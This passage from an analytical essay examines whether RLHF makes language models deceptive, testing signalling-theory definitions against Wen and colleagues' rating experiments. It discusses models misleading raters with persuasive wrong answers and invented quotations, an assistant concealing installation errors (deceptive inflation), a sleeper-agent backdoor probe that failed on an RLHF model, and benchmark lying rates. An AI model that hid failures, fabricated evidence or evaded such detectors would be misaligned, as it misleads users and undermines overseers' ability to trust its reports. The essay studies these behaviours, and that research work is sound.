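The model is now overconfident, but its answers are right more often. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes a more extreme example, a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does simple sums with a calculator, and otherwise replies that it doesn't know. This system never states a falsehood, but it is not calibrated in the paper's sense.

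The GPT-4 graphs are also limited as evidence about reference policies because they show a model straight after pretraining, whereas a reference policy has usually been through supervised fine-tuning as well. Wen and colleagues' reading model had by then been trained to imitate debaters, and *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* reports that the released version chose option B 88.5% of the time. This is a reason not to assume that good calibration survived the fine-tuning. It does not prove poor calibration, because a model with only a slight preference for B will nearly always choose it if the software takes the most probable answer.

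### A model rewarded for being right

Another baseline is a model given just as much reinforcement learning but rewarded for correctness. Wen and colleagues trained such models for both tasks, rewarding a reading answer only if it chose the right option and a program only if it passed every test. Raters then judged answers to 160 of the original 250 questions.

Correctness rose on both tasks, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The false-acceptance rate rose much less than under the rewards based on human judgment. This comparison rules out the explanation that any reinforcement learning would have made wrong answers equally persuasive, which a comparison with the reference policy alone cannot do.

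Suppose raters accept 45% of wrong answers from the reference policy, 50% after training on correctness and 70% after training on approval. Training on approval then raises the rate by 25 points compared with the reference policy, but by 20 compared with the model trained on correctness. The five-point difference could come from changes that reinforcement learning produces under either reward, such as tidier answers.

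The two tasks need different interpretations. On the reading task, the reward did not depend on the argument, so training gave the model no incentive to improve it. Its explanations were generally unconvincing, and raters often chose "unsure", which the researchers counted as a rejection. Fewer raters were misled, but largely because the arguments were weak. On the programming task, raters became more confident and their confidence matched the truth better, as one would hope with a more honest sender.

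The reading model also had little room to improve. If it was trained on the same shortened stories, it could hardly have done better than about 56%, based on Chandna and colleagues' figures. The sample was also small. If half of the 160 answers were wrong, each false-acceptance rate was based on about 80 verdicts and had a standard error of nearly six points.

### Deceptive inflation

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies RLHF in which the human sees only part of what the model does. Its definition includes a baseline policy, π_ref, which is not the model before RLHF. In the main theorem, π_ref is a truly optimal policy, the best any model could do by the human's own standards.

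Let G be the true value of everything the model does in one attempt at a task, and G_obs the value that the human expects after seeing part of it. The human's overestimation and underestimation errors are

E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G) and E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs).

Averaging over everything a policy does gives its true performance J, its apparent performance J_obs, and its average errors Ē⁺ and Ē⁻. Lang and colleagues use these to define two faults relative to the comparison policy. A policy shows **deceptive inflation** if its Ē⁺ and J_obs are both higher, and **overjustification** if its Ē⁻ and J are both lower.

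Their example of deceptive inflation is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. If the log is empty, the human can't tell whether the assistant skipped the installation or concealed a failure. If the human is too trusting, RLHF teaches the assistant to conceal failures. In a simulation, the assistant switched between hiding errors and installing normally at exactly the level of suspicion the theory predicted. Overjustification is like a doctoral student spending a whole weekly meeting proving how hard they worked. The adviser is better informed, but the meeting is less useful because it leaves no time to plan what to do next.

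The theorem states that if RLHF leads to a policy that is best by appearances but not truly optimal, that policy must show at least one of these faults relative to any truly optimal policy that is not also best by appearances. It assumes unlimited comparison data and that what the human sees depends only on what happened, without random noise. The proof starts from an identity that holds for every policy:

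J_obs − J = Ē⁺ − Ē⁻.

Moving from the truly optimal policy to the one that looks best raises J_obs and lowers J, so J_obs − J increases. This difference equals Ē⁺ − Ē⁻, so overestimation (Ē⁺) must rise or underestimation (Ē⁻) must fall. If overestimation rises along with apparent performance, the result is deceptive inflation. If underestimation falls along with true performance, the result is overjustification.

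When answers are either right (worth 1) or wrong (worth 0) and raters either accept or reject them, J is the share of answers that are right and J_obs is the approval rate. Ē⁺ is the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted, and Ē⁻ is the share that are right but rejected. In the example with convincing answers, raters accepted 75% of the trained model's answers, and 30% of all its answers were wrong but accepted. Whether this model meets the definition depends on the policy it is compared with.

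| Comparison policy | Its wrong and accepted answers | Its approval rate | Does the trained model show deceptive inflation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model before RLHF | 20% | 50% | Yes |
| A starting model with more persuasive errors | 35% | 60% | No |
| A model that is always right but that raters accept 60% of the time | 0% | 60% | Yes |
| A model that is always right and that raters always accept | 0% | 100% | No |

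The second row shows how a dishonest starting model can hide deception. Training that model with a reward for both correctness and persuasiveness could produce the same trained model, but there would then be no deceptive inflation under the definition. A reading model that starts by imitating advocates for wrong answers might appear to have become honest, even if it still misled people nearly a third of the time.

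The last row is stranger, because the trained model avoids being classed as deceptive only when it is compared with a perfect model. It misleads raters far more often than the perfect model but wins less approval, so it fails the condition that stands in for benefit. Fallis and Lewis's females also fail the benefit condition when silence would have earned them 12. Lang and colleagues' theorem avoids this case by requiring a truly optimal policy that does not also appear best.

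Lang and colleagues cite Wen and colleagues' experiment as evidence of behaviour in line with deceptive inflation. But that experiment compares the trained model with the model before RLHF, as in the first row, while the theorem compares it with an optimal model, as in the third. The model trained on correctness is the experiment's closest match to the theorem's baseline, but on the reading task the shortened stories probably kept it far from optimal.

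## Whether the measured results meet the definitions

Wen and colleagues expected that if RLHF makes a model more misleading, approval would rise out of proportion to correctness, and raters' evaluation error rate and false-acceptance rate would rise too. All three of their runs fit this description. Under the signalling definitions, however, a signal is deceptive only if it makes the receiver's credences less accurate and a gain or a history of selection explains why the sender uses it. A model can fit most of Wen and colleagues' description without changing what a well-informed reader can learn from its answers.

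### A reader who knows the frequencies

In the earlier example with convincing and unconvincing answers, training tripled the weight of every convincing answer, right or wrong.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 50% | 55% |
| Approval rate | 50% | 75% |
| False-acceptance rate | 40% | 67% |
| Convincing answers that are right | 60% | 60% |
| Unconvincing answers that are right | 40% | 40% |
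| Evaluation error rate | 40% | 40% |

A hypothetical calibrated reader gives convincing answers a 60% chance of being right and unconvincing ones a 40% chance, and accepts only the convincing ones. Both before and after training, these credences match the true frequencies and the reader's mean log score is −0.97.

The frequencies stay the same because training multiplies the right and wrong convincing answers by the same factor, which cancels when we divide one by their total. The same thing happens whenever the reward depends only on the signal. If every answer that sends signal m has weight w(m), then

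new P(right given m) = [P(right, m) × w(m)] / [P(right, m) × w(m) + P(wrong, m) × w(m)] = old P(right given m).

A calibrated reader still makes mistakes. Convincing wrong answers, which make this reader too confident that they are right, grow from 20% to 30% of all answers with training. Right answers that the reader wrongly rejects fall from 20% to 10%. Training has therefore replaced some false rejections with false acceptances, but a false-acceptance rate doesn't include the drop in false rejections.

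### Where the extra approvals came from

The experiment found more than this swap. With the general reward model, the evaluation error rate rose from 40.8% to 48.2%. The published changes also show which answers gained approval. As calculated earlier, wrong answers that raters accepted rose by 9.3 points as a share of all answers. The corresponding formula for right answers is

share of all answers that are right and accepted = (approval rate + correctness − evaluation error rate) / 2,

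which gives a change of (9.4 − 1.8 − 7.4) / 2 = 0.1 points. In the made-up example, right answers supplied 15 of the 25 points of extra approval. Here they supplied almost none.

Wen and colleagues do not publish the four shares, but one can estimate them. The next table uses 52% for correctness before RLHF and assumes that raters accepted 46.7% of all the reference policy's wrong answers, the published rate for questions that both models got wrong.

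| Kind of answer | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Right, accepted | 33.6% | 33.7% |
| Right, rejected | 18.4% | 16.5% |
| Wrong, accepted | 22.4% | 31.7% |
| Wrong, rejected | 25.6% | 18.1% |

On these estimates, the answers that raters accepted were right 60% of the time before RLHF and 52% afterwards. If training had only produced more answers of the kinds that raters already accepted, with the same reliability, the error rate would have stayed at about 41%. Instead, raters became more likely to accept the model's wrong answers but no more likely to accept its right ones.

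If correctness stayed flat in the other two runs, acceptances of correct answers also hardly changed in programming and fell by about 5 points with the task-specific reward model.

With 250 answers per model, the change in either kind of acceptance has a standard error of about 4 points, and reweighting the sample probably makes it larger. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the 9.3-point rise, but where the measured change was 0.1 points, the true change could be several points in either direction. The comparison of each rater's error rates on the two models (p = 0.003) is better evidence that raters made more mistakes.

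### From verdicts to log scores

A verdict is not a credence, so calculating accuracy from it requires an assumption. Suppose raters start at 50%, accepting an answer means a credence of 75% in the model's choice, and rejecting it means 25%. When the model is wrong, a rater who accepts has a credence of 25% in the truth and a log score of −2. A rater who rejects has a credence of 75% and a log score of −0.415. With the general reward model, the mean log score on wrong answers was therefore

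0.467 × (−2) + 0.533 × (−0.415) = −1.16

before RLHF, and the same calculation with a false-acceptance rate of 70.2% gives −1.53 afterwards.

| Average on wrong answers | At the start | Reference policy | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence in the truth | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| Log score (higher is better) | −1 | −1.16 | −1.53 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.83 |

By all three measures, raters did worse on the trained model's errors than on the reference policy's, and worse than if they had kept their starting credences. On the reference policy's errors, mean credence in the truth rose slightly, as if the wrong answers had helped, but the log and Brier scores got worse.

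The three measures give different results only for averages, because each individual rater either gained or lost by all three. A rater whose credence in the truth falls from 50% to 25% loses one bit, while a rater whose credence rises from 50% to 75% gains only 0.585 bits, so a nearly even mixture of the two lowers the average log score. Mean credence treats the two changes as equal in size. It is also a bad measure to reward, because someone who is 60% sure of an option would expect to score highest by claiming to be certain.

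The conclusion about the trained model holds at any rater confidence above 50%, not only at 75%, provided that confidence is the same for acceptances and rejections. Raters accepted more than half of the model's wrong answers, so their mean log score on those answers is below −1. For the reference policy's wrong answers, the mean is below −1 only if confidence is above about 57%. The confidence figure matters more for the size of the change. RLHF lowered the mean log score on wrong answers by 0.235 × log₂(c / (1 − c)), where c is the raters' confidence in their verdicts. The drop is 0.14 bits at 60%, 0.37 at 75% and 0.74 at 90%.

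The real change may be larger, since raters accepted more wrong arguments with 100% confidence after RLHF. The published rates also count "unsure" as a rejection, which gives unsure raters a credence of 75% in the truth instead of 50%. Correcting this would lower both averages. None of these scores separates the effect of the argument from the effect of the story, which raters could also see.

### Why informed raters gain on average

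The scores so far cover only wrong answers. An average over all answers can be split into what the signal could have taught raters and what they lost by misreading it. Let P(s given m) be the true frequency of state s when signal m occurs, and q(s given m) the rater's credence. If raters start with the true frequencies P(s), the mean change in their log score is

sum over all s and m of P(s, m) × [log₂ q(s given m) − log₂ P(s)].

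Adding and subtracting log₂ P(s given m) inside the brackets splits this into

sum of P(s, m) × log₂ [P(s given m) / P(s)] − sum of P(s, m) × log₂ [P(s given m) / q(s given m)].

The first sum is the mutual information between states and signals, and the second is an average KL divergence. Therefore

mean change in log score = I(S; M) − average of KL(P(S given m), q(S given m)).

Neither term on the right can be negative. Raters who know the policy have credences equal to the true frequencies, so the second term is zero and they gain I(S; M) on average. A model can mislead them on particular questions but not on average. For a signal to reduce average accuracy, raters must be wrong about what it means, and wrong by more than it could have taught them. (If their starting credences are wrong too, there is a third term, KL between the true frequencies and those credences, which adds to the gain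 because they have more to learn.)

The reading runs illustrate this if we take the two options as the states and the option the rater endorses as the signal. As before, suppose raters have 75% credence in the option they endorse. Suppose also that the options are equally likely to be right and that mistakes are equally common in both directions.

| Reward model and stage | Information in bits | Average divergence | Mean change in log score |
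|---|---|---|---|
| General, before RLHF | 0.025 | 0.086 | −0.062 |
| General, after RLHF | 0.001 | 0.180 | −0.179 |
| Task-specific, before RLHF | 0.015 | 0.110 | −0.095 |
| Task-specific, after RLHF | 0.021 | 0.363 | −0.342 |

With the general reward model, about four-fifths of the extra loss after RLHF came from greater divergence and one-fifth from lost information. With the task-specific reward model, information increased slightly, so all of the extra loss came from divergence. A finer description of the signal would increase the information and the divergence by the same amount, leaving the last column unchanged.

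Skyrms describes an extreme version of the task-specific result. In Lewis's game, the signals can carry as much information as possible while the receiver responds to every one with the wrong act. He suggests we might then say that misinformation has been transmitted. The raters, who were wrong 58.5% of the time, showed a much weaker form of this.

### Raters who have not caught up

Informed raters cannot lose accuracy on average, so the loss in the experiment depends on raters not knowing the policy. It can still count as deception under Fallis and Lewis's framework, which they say doesn't require the receiver to make the best possible response to the sender's strategy. They usually assume such a response to show that deception can succeed even against a receiver who knows about it, as at a poker table. They also accept deception outside equilibrium, where at least one player could do better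 by changing strategy.

In their example, the earlier game with three types of female and two signals, signal 1 starts to mislead males when some amphibious females begin to send it. Selection continues until every amphibious female sends signal 1, which then means "terrestrial or amphibious". The signal no longer misleads anyone, because it only rules out the purely aquatic type. By the log score, signal 1 misleads males about amphibious females only while fewer than half of those females send it.

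Convincing wrong answers follow the same pattern. Suppose an informed reader is told only that an answer is the kind raters accept. Given the estimated shares for the general reward model, the reader's credence that the answer is wrong would fall from 48% to 40% before RLHF, but only from 49.8% to 48.5% afterwards. If the answer is wrong, the reader loses 0.26 bits with the reference policy and 0.04 bits with the trained model. RLHF made each persuasive error less misleading for this reader, because such errors had become so common that an answer's persuasiveness was little evidence that it was correct.

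The raters in the experiment could not have known this, because they did not know which model had written an answer and had seen only a few of its answers. If they had been perfectly calibrated to the reference policy, with a credence of 59% in whichever option an answer endorsed, they would have gained 0.025 bits per answer from that policy and lost 0.015 from the trained one. This small loss comes entirely from the model changing while the raters' beliefs about it stayed the same.

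Real users often haven't learned how reliable a model is before developers replace it. A single round of training followed by a single test can show that raters have not yet adjusted to the new model, but not how long that would last. A definition of deception that required equilibrium could not be applied to such an experiment.

### Gains and losses

Skyrms's definition also requires the sender's payoff to be strictly higher, and the receiver's strictly lower, than if the receiver had known the truth, as Artiga and Paternotte (2017) spell out in *Deception*. Raters who accepted a wrong answer did get a lower payoff, since Wen and colleagues paid less for incorrect verdicts on both tasks. But the policy, as the sender, did not get a higher payoff, because the raters' verdicts did not affect its reward. So on a literal reading, no answer in the study deceived a rater in Skyrms's sense, even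 if it gave the rater false beliefs.

Fallis and Lewis's definition requires that something reinforce the misleading signal. The programming run meets this condition, because the reward for passing two simple tests favoured exactly those incorrect programs that would survive a rater's quick check. In one case, the reference policy's program failed the rater's first test and every test in the full set. The trained model's program was better, passing 26.8% of the full set, but it was also more misleading, because it passed all four of the rater's tests and fully convinced the rater.

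The reading runs probably meet the condition too, but nobody has checked whether persuasive errors received more reward than unpersuasive ones. The persuasive errors may only have accompanied something else that received more reward, like the wrong hints in the arithmetic experiment.

### Uses that would undermine the signal

In a 2011 review of Skyrms's book, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed a different test. He distinguishes maintaining uses of a signal, which help keep the arrangement between senders and receivers stable, from non-maintaining uses, which would destroy it if they became more common. He identifies deception with non-maintaining uses. For example, an alarm call works because predators are usually near when animals give it. A call with no predator near is non-maintaining, because if false alarms became common enough, other animals would stop running away.

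Fallis and Lewis define a non-maintaining use precisely. Sending signal M in state S is a non-maintaining use if, were the sender to use M more and more often in S, the receiver would at some point do better to change its current response to M.

For raters, the signal is a convincing answer, the state is "wrong" and the response is to accept. Accepting is the better response only if convincing answers are right more often than wrong. If we treat the answers that raters accepted as the convincing ones, the definitions of the rates imply that

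right and accepted − wrong and accepted = correctness − evaluation error rate.

With the general reward model, the share of answers that were correct and convincing exceeded the share that were wrong and convincing by about 11 points before RLHF and 2 points after it. If slightly more of the trained model's answers had been wrong and convincing, an informed rater would have done better to reject convincing answers. In programming, the difference fell from about 4 points to −11. Raters who spent nine minutes testing each of the trained model's programs were wrong 45.7% of the time, but they would have been wrong only about 35% of the time if they had rejected every program unread. The persuasive errors in both runs were therefore deceptive by Godfrey-Smith's test.

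Martínez (2015) makes the idea precise in another way, which gives a different result. His *Deception in Sender–Receiver Games* presents games in which deceptive signals can become arbitrarily common without undermining the transfer of information. Fallis and Lewis report that his version of the test counts a use as non-maintaining if the receiver would end up responding to every signal in the same way. If all the wrong answers in the run with the general reward model had been convincing, and the right ones had stayed as they were, every unconvincing answer would have been right and most convincing ones wrong. An informed rater would then have reversed the usual responses, accepting the unconvincing answers and rejecting the convincing ones. Because that rater would still respond differently to the two kinds of answer, the persuasive errors would not count as non-maintaining on this version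 of the test.

Fallis and Lewis reject Godfrey-Smith's test altogether, using the three-state game in which both terrestrial and amphibious females prefer the beach. Terrestrial females mostly send signal 1 and amphibious females mostly send signal 2, but each type sends the other's signal two-ninths of the time. An amphibious female who sends signal 1 misleads the male and gets her best payoff. Even if amphibious females always did this, the male would still do best by going to the beach, so misleading him is a maintaining use. Her use of signal 2 is honest and informative, but it is non-maintaining because if she sent it more than eight-ninths of the time, he would become confident enough of her type to prefer the water.

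The second half of this argument does not apply to the rating task, because if more right answers were convincing, raters would only have more reason to accept convincing answers. The first half does apply, and it matters most for accurate models.

### Deception as a function

Artiga and Paternotte drop benefit and harm from the definition of deception. They point out that people tell white lies that help the listener and even lies that hurt the liar, and argue that biological deception could take the same forms. In one of their hypothetical cases, an animal detects a new kind of predator and warns its group with the call for a different one. The call misinforms the group but helps it escape, though by a second-best route, and makes the caller easier to catch. Such a call could still evolve if it saves enough of the caller's relatives.

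Their own definition has two conditions. A state or trait is deceptive if and only if

- it has the function of causing a misinformative state, or of preventing the receiver from acquiring some piece of information, and
- it does lead to a misinformative state.

A trait's function is the effect that explains why the trait exists. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have them, so only pumping is their function. Artiga and Paternotte use this idea of function to separate deception from error. A monkey that mistakes a shadow for a leopard and gives an alarm call misinforms its group. But such calls exist because they often carry correct information, so misinforming is not their function.

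The definition doesn't mention payoffs, so it doesn't matter that the raters supplied no reward. It depends on why training favoured the answers. The programming run gave the clearest case of reinforcement, but it fits the definition poorly because training favoured programs for passing two tests. Nobody's belief played any part in that selection, so the raters' false beliefs were a side effect. This is true even though the researchers wrote the reward to imitate human raters, because an imitation of a judgment is not a belief that a program can make false.

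The reading runs have a stronger case for meeting the definitions, because real people's verdicts or preferences had shaped the reward models. But the result depends on which feature of the answers we consider. Coherent, confident prose wins approval whether the answer is right or wrong, so the false beliefs it sometimes causes may again be a side effect. An invented quotation, however, gives the reader a false belief about the story whichever option is right. If invented quotations earned more reward because the judges behind the reward model had trusted quotations, then causing that false belief is a good candidate for their function.

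The model already invented quotations before RLHF, perhaps because it had learned to imitate debaters who quoted from the text. Artiga and Paternotte discuss a similar case, in which a sudden mutation makes part of a population misuse a signal. They count this as a collective error because the misuse did not spread through its effect on receivers. The model's early inventions look like errors of this kind. They would become deceptive only if training kept or increased them because of what they led judges to believe. One training run could be enough, since Artiga and Paternotte adopt the view that a function can come from recent selection. Wen and colleagues report that invented evidence became more convincing, but not whether it became more common or how much reward it earned.

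A later version of the theory fits the invented quotations even better. *Deception as Mimicry* (Artiga and Paternotte, 2023) defines deception as a kind of mimicry in which a trait partly copies something else, called the model, and has the function of causing the same representation in the receiver as the model would, but with false content. The copy need not be good. One viper's tail looks only roughly like a spider but still lures birds that don't look closely. An invented quotation copies the look of a real one, and raters with three minutes for a 5,000-token story could not look closely at everything.

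The clause about preventing someone from acquiring information makes the definition broader than Fallis and Lewis's. *Skyrms on the Possibility of Universal Deception* attributes a similarly broad view to the philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, who hold that leaving people less well informed than they could have been can be enough for deception. After RLHF with the general reward model, raters who could read the whole story did barely better than chance. If people given only the story would have done clearly better, the model's answers kept the raters from learning something, even if no rater ended up less accurate than at the start. Testing this would require a group that saw only the story.

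### Each condition and the missing text

The table shows whether persuasive wrong answers meet each condition, with the raters as receivers. The last column covers the main criticism of the experiment, that the code removed most of each story and part of some programming problems.

| Condition | Reading | Programming | What the missing text changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credences become less accurate (Skyrms, Fallis and Lewis; also the second condition of Artiga and Paternotte) | Unmeasured, but likely | Unmeasured, but likely | Nothing about these raters, but perhaps the size of the effect elsewhere |
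| Sender does better than with an informed receiver (Skyrms) | Unmet | Unmet | Nothing |
| Receiver does worse than if informed (Skyrms) | Met | Met | Nothing |
| Something reinforces the misleading signal (Fallis and Lewis) | Unmeasured | Met | In reading, the reinforcement might disappear |
| More frequent use would undermine the signal (Godfrey-Smith) | Met | Met | In reading, the result would probably reverse |
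| The signal has the function of misinforming (Artiga and Paternotte) | Unmeasured | Unmet | In reading, the case could become stronger or weaker |

Accuracy is "unmeasured" because nobody recorded what raters believed beforehand. For the reading task, we can reasonably assume they started near 50%, as the judges in the debate study nearly always did. For the programming task, a rater who accepted a wrong program was misled unless they were already just as confident in it before reading it, which is unlikely if they knew the problem was hard.

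The missing stories matter most for reinforcement. If the reward model had the story and a check on quotations, it could penalise inventions, which might reduce or remove the advantage of persuasive errors. In programming, a wrong program earned the full reward by passing two simple tests, and neither the shortened problems nor the limit on program length changes that.

The missing text supports the functional account in one way and weakens it in another. A reward model without the story can only score an answer by how it looks, which supports the view that training selected for appearance. But a policy that never received the relevant page had no real evidence to quote, so it may have invented evidence to fill the gap. A fault in the code may explain these inventions better than any effect on judges.

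Godfrey-Smith's test gives the strangest result, because it would not count the model's persuasive errors as deceptive. When the researchers who reran the experiment restored the stories, the model was right 72% of the time. Even if the other 28% of its answers were all completely convincing, raters would still do best to accept convincing answers as long as at least 39% of the right ones were convincing too. In the original run, raters accepted about 65% of right answers, so persuasive errors could not become common enough to undermine the signal. Yet each error could leave a rater confidently wrong, and training might have rewarded it for doing so. Fallis and Lewis's definition could still count these errors as deceptive, which seems right, because people have less reason to check an adviser who is usually correct.

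## Whether the model must know that its answer is wrong

None of the conditions in that table requires the model to know that its answer is wrong. People usually expect a definition of deception to include some such requirement. If an adviser believes their own bad advice, we might call them incompetent but would hesitate to call them deceptive.

### The case for requiring knowledge

In the classical signalling game, the sender observes the state before choosing a signal, so it never misleads anyone through ignorance. Fallis and Lewis note that, from the sender's standpoint, the probability of each state is already zero or one.

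The survey *AI Deception* partly keeps the requirement that the model know its answer is wrong, by comparing the receiver's belief with the signaller's belief instead of with the facts. Suppose a model believes option B is right but persuades a reader that A is, and A turns out to be right. The signal can still count as deceptive because the reader's belief, though true, differs from the model's.

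In *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, Taylor and Bergen (2025) define deception without referring to the model's beliefs or intentions. They count an output as deceptive only if it communicates the opposite of a truth that was available to the model in its training data or prompt. The output must also help the model carry out its instructions if a credulous, rational recipient acts on it.

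Whether the model knows the right answer also matters in practice. Detecting a lie, or getting the right answer out of the model, can work only if the model has that answer and gives a wrong one. The survey therefore recommends better data and calibration for invented content, and adversarial tests and causal experiments for deception.

### The case against

A harmless butterfly that looks like a poisonous one knows nothing about poison, and its wings had their pattern before it met any bird. Fallis and Lewis say that such species "have simply evolved to mislead", and natural selection fully explains the pattern.

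Artiga and Paternotte give an even simpler example. Passion flowers have nothing resembling beliefs, but they can mimic the eggs of *Heliconius* butterflies, whose larvae eat the plants. The butterflies avoid what look like eggs.

The sender in the classical game doesn't have to observe anything in the ordinary sense. The theory requires only that the probability of each signal can differ between states. In the mating game, an amphibious female doesn't need to find out what type she is, because her genes can make her signal probabilities depend on her type.

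Artiga and Paternotte also point out that it may be hard to tell whether a monkey's deceptive behaviour is intentional. A definition that covers both intentional and unintentional deception lets biologists classify the behaviour without settling that question first. The same reasoning applies to language models, whose beliefs are at least as controversial as a monkey's.

Mimicry poses a problem for signalling-game definitions of deception. Fallis and Lewis, in *Animal deception and the content of signals*, observe that the receiver of a mimic's signal learns something true, that it is facing either the real thing or a mimic, and so does not seem to be misled. They offer a new account of what signals mean to explain how it is misled. Requiring the mimic to know that it is a mimic would not solve the problem, because the problem is about what the receiver learns.

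The signalling definition of deception does not need to require that the model knows its answer is wrong. The strongest reason for such a requirement is that it separates deception from honest error, but signalling theory already separates them by whether the sender benefits. Knowledge is still required for a claim that the model is lying or hiding what it knows.

### Variation, encoding and use

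"Knowing" could mean several things here. Let S be the state, Z the model's activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer) and Y the answer. A knowledge condition could require any of these:

- **Variation.** The answer depends statistically on the state, so I(S; Y) is greater than zero.
- **Encoding.** The activations contain the truth in a readable form, so a simple classifier can predict S from Z on new questions.
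- **Use.** The encoding affects what the model says, so changing it and leaving the rest of Z alone would change Y.

The model computes its answer Y from its activations Z, so by the data-processing inequality I(S; Y) cannot exceed I(S; Z). The answer can therefore vary with the state S only if the activations carry some information about S, though they can also carry information that does not appear in the answer.

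| Sender | Variation | Encoding | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mimicking butterfly | No | No | No |
| Adviser who hasn't read the story and always picks B | No | No | No |
| Seller who has read the specification and says yes to everything | No | Yes | No |
| Liar who has read the story and always picks the wrong option | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Honest adviser who has read the story | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Even the most demanding of these conditions cannot distinguish a liar from an honest adviser, because both rely on what they know. To identify the liar, an experimenter would have to show that the sender prefers the false answer because of what it achieves.

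The butterfly's pattern misleads birds because other butterflies with that pattern are poisonous. Similarly, a language model's invented quotations can mislead readers who are used to real ones, even if the model's own quotations carry no information.

### A policy that could not see the passage

The reading model in Wen and colleagues' experiment hardly meets any of these conditions. The training code had removed the relevant part of the story for most questions, and the model was right about half the time. When each option is right equally often,

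accuracy = 1/2 + 1/2 × [P(model picks A given A is right) − P(model picks A given B is right)].

If accuracy is exactly 50%, the two probabilities are equal, so the model's choice gives no information about which option is right. At 52%, the accuracy before RLHF, they differ by four percentage points, and the choice gives only about 0.001 bits of information if mistakes are equally common in both directions. The choice of a model that was always right would give one bit. The model's argument could add a little more information, for instance by quoting a real fragment of the story.

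The model's activations also can't encode a fact that is missing from the prompt, unless the model can infer it from the wording of the question or remembers the story from pretraining. So for most questions, the model's wrong answers were not lies about which option was right.

The reading model's quotations might have been bluffs. The survey describes bluffing as exaggerating one's capabilities, for example by displaying more knowledge or confidence than one has. A poker player who bets heavily without looking at his cards doesn't know that his hand is weak, but he does know that he hasn't looked. The reading model had no information showing which option was right, but its prompt did contain enough to check whether a quotation came from the text it had been given. The model could therefore meet a knowledge condition for "this quotation is in the text" while failing it for "option A is right".

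Wen and colleagues did not test whether the model's activations distinguish copied quotations from invented ones. If the model had learned to imitate quotations from pages it never received, its invented quotations were bad guesses in a misleading format rather than bluffs.

DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, prefers a third description, indifference to truth. This draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between the liar, who has to keep track of the truth to hide it, and the bullshitter, who doesn't care whether what he says is true. One of DeVilling's examples is a chatbot that gave the exact time in Tokyo and, when challenged, admitted it had no access to a clock. DeVilling argues that RLHF produces this behaviour because it rewards answers for the impression they make, leaving "a reward landscape where truth carries no gradient".

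That is almost literally true of the original reading runs, in which the reward model had no story to check answers against, but it is too strong as a description of RLHF in general. When Chandna and colleagues restored the stories and repaired the set-up, training against a reward model built from ordinary human preferences made the model much more accurate, so truth did affect the reward once the reward model had some way to detect it.

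Indifference also doesn't rule out deception in the signalling sense, since the butterfly deceives in that sense without any concern for the truth. The reading model was indifferent about which option was right and may have been bluffing about its evidence. It was functionally deceptive if training had rewarded its inventions for persuading people. Under the survey's comparison of beliefs, if we assume the model gave the two options even odds, every rater it convinced held a belief that differed from its own, even those it convinced of the right option.

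### A probe that worked on a sleeper agent

Wen and colleagues examined one of their trained models with a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. They adapted a method that had worked on a "sleeper agent", a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt.

The original method needs only two short texts in which someone asks whether the assistant is a helpful AI. The assistant answers yes in one and no in the other. Subtracting the model's activations on one text from its activations on the other gives a direction, and the probe scores a new answer by how far its activations lie along that direction. Wen and colleagues replaced this projection with a small neural network, tried many settings and layers, and reported the best result.

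They measured success by AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen bad answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 50%. The original method had reached 99.3% on the sleeper agent's programs. Their version also worked well on that model, but it did little better than guessing on their own RLHF model, even with the most favourable settings.

This is good evidence for their conclusion that a detector which succeeds on a deliberately corrupted model may fail on one that became misleading through RLHF, but weak evidence that the RLHF model did not encode the truth. A sleeper agent writes flawed programs in a special mode that the trigger switches on, so a probe can succeed by detecting the mode, without any information about whether a program works. The RLHF model had no such mode. Its right and wrong answers came from the same reward-seeking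 behaviour, and the question "Are you a helpful AI?" would not obviously separate them.

The result is therefore consistent with a model that does not encode which of its programs are wrong, or one that encodes this in a form the probe was not designed to find. A better test would train a probe on the model's own programs, labelled by the full set of unit tests, and then try it on new problems. It would also compare the probe with a classifier that receives only the text of each program, because long or tangled programs may be more likely to fail regardless of what the model encodes. The most informative cases would be the wrong programs that raters accepted. If the probe could identify those, the model would have contained information about the programs' errors that the raters did not receive.

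### Honesty without accuracy

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, separate two properties that many evaluations confuse. A model is accurate if its beliefs match the facts, and honest if its statements match its beliefs. Suppose option A is right and a reader accepts whatever the model says:

| Model believes | Model says | Honest? | Effect on the reader |
|---|---|---|---|
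| A | A | Yes | Informed |
| B | B | Yes | Misled |
| A | B | No | Misled |
| B | A | No | Informed |

A benchmark for honesty measures whether the model says what it believes, while a test of the receiver's accuracy measures whether the receiver ends up with a true belief. The two therefore give different results for sincere mistakes and for lies that happen to be true.

Ren and colleagues define a belief as an answer that the model gives consistently when it is under no pressure to say otherwise. They first put the model in a situation that rewards a falsehood, such as writing a press statement. They then ask about the same fact three times in neutral terms, and for yes-or-no facts they add two indirect questions. Another language model extracts the position in each reply, and a program compares the two positions. In a sample of 150 cases, this procedure matched manual labels 86.4% of the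 time.

The full dataset has 1,500 cases. Ten leading models of early 2025, since replaced by newer ones, lied in between 26.6% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63.0% (Grok 2) of cases. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). A more accurate model is therefore not necessarily more honest, at least under pressure. The study did not compare models before and after RLHF, so its results can't be used to determine what RLHF contributed.

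These rules would rarely have counted the reading model's answers as lies. If its neutral answers had varied, the benchmark would have recorded that it had no belief, and without a belief it could not be counted as lying. If it had chosen B almost every time, as the policies in the rerun chose a single letter, it might have seemed to believe B sincerely, though swapping the order of the options would expose that habit. Either way, its honesty score, which is one minus the share of lies, would be very high, and it could still mislead raters.

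### When the truth is in the prompt

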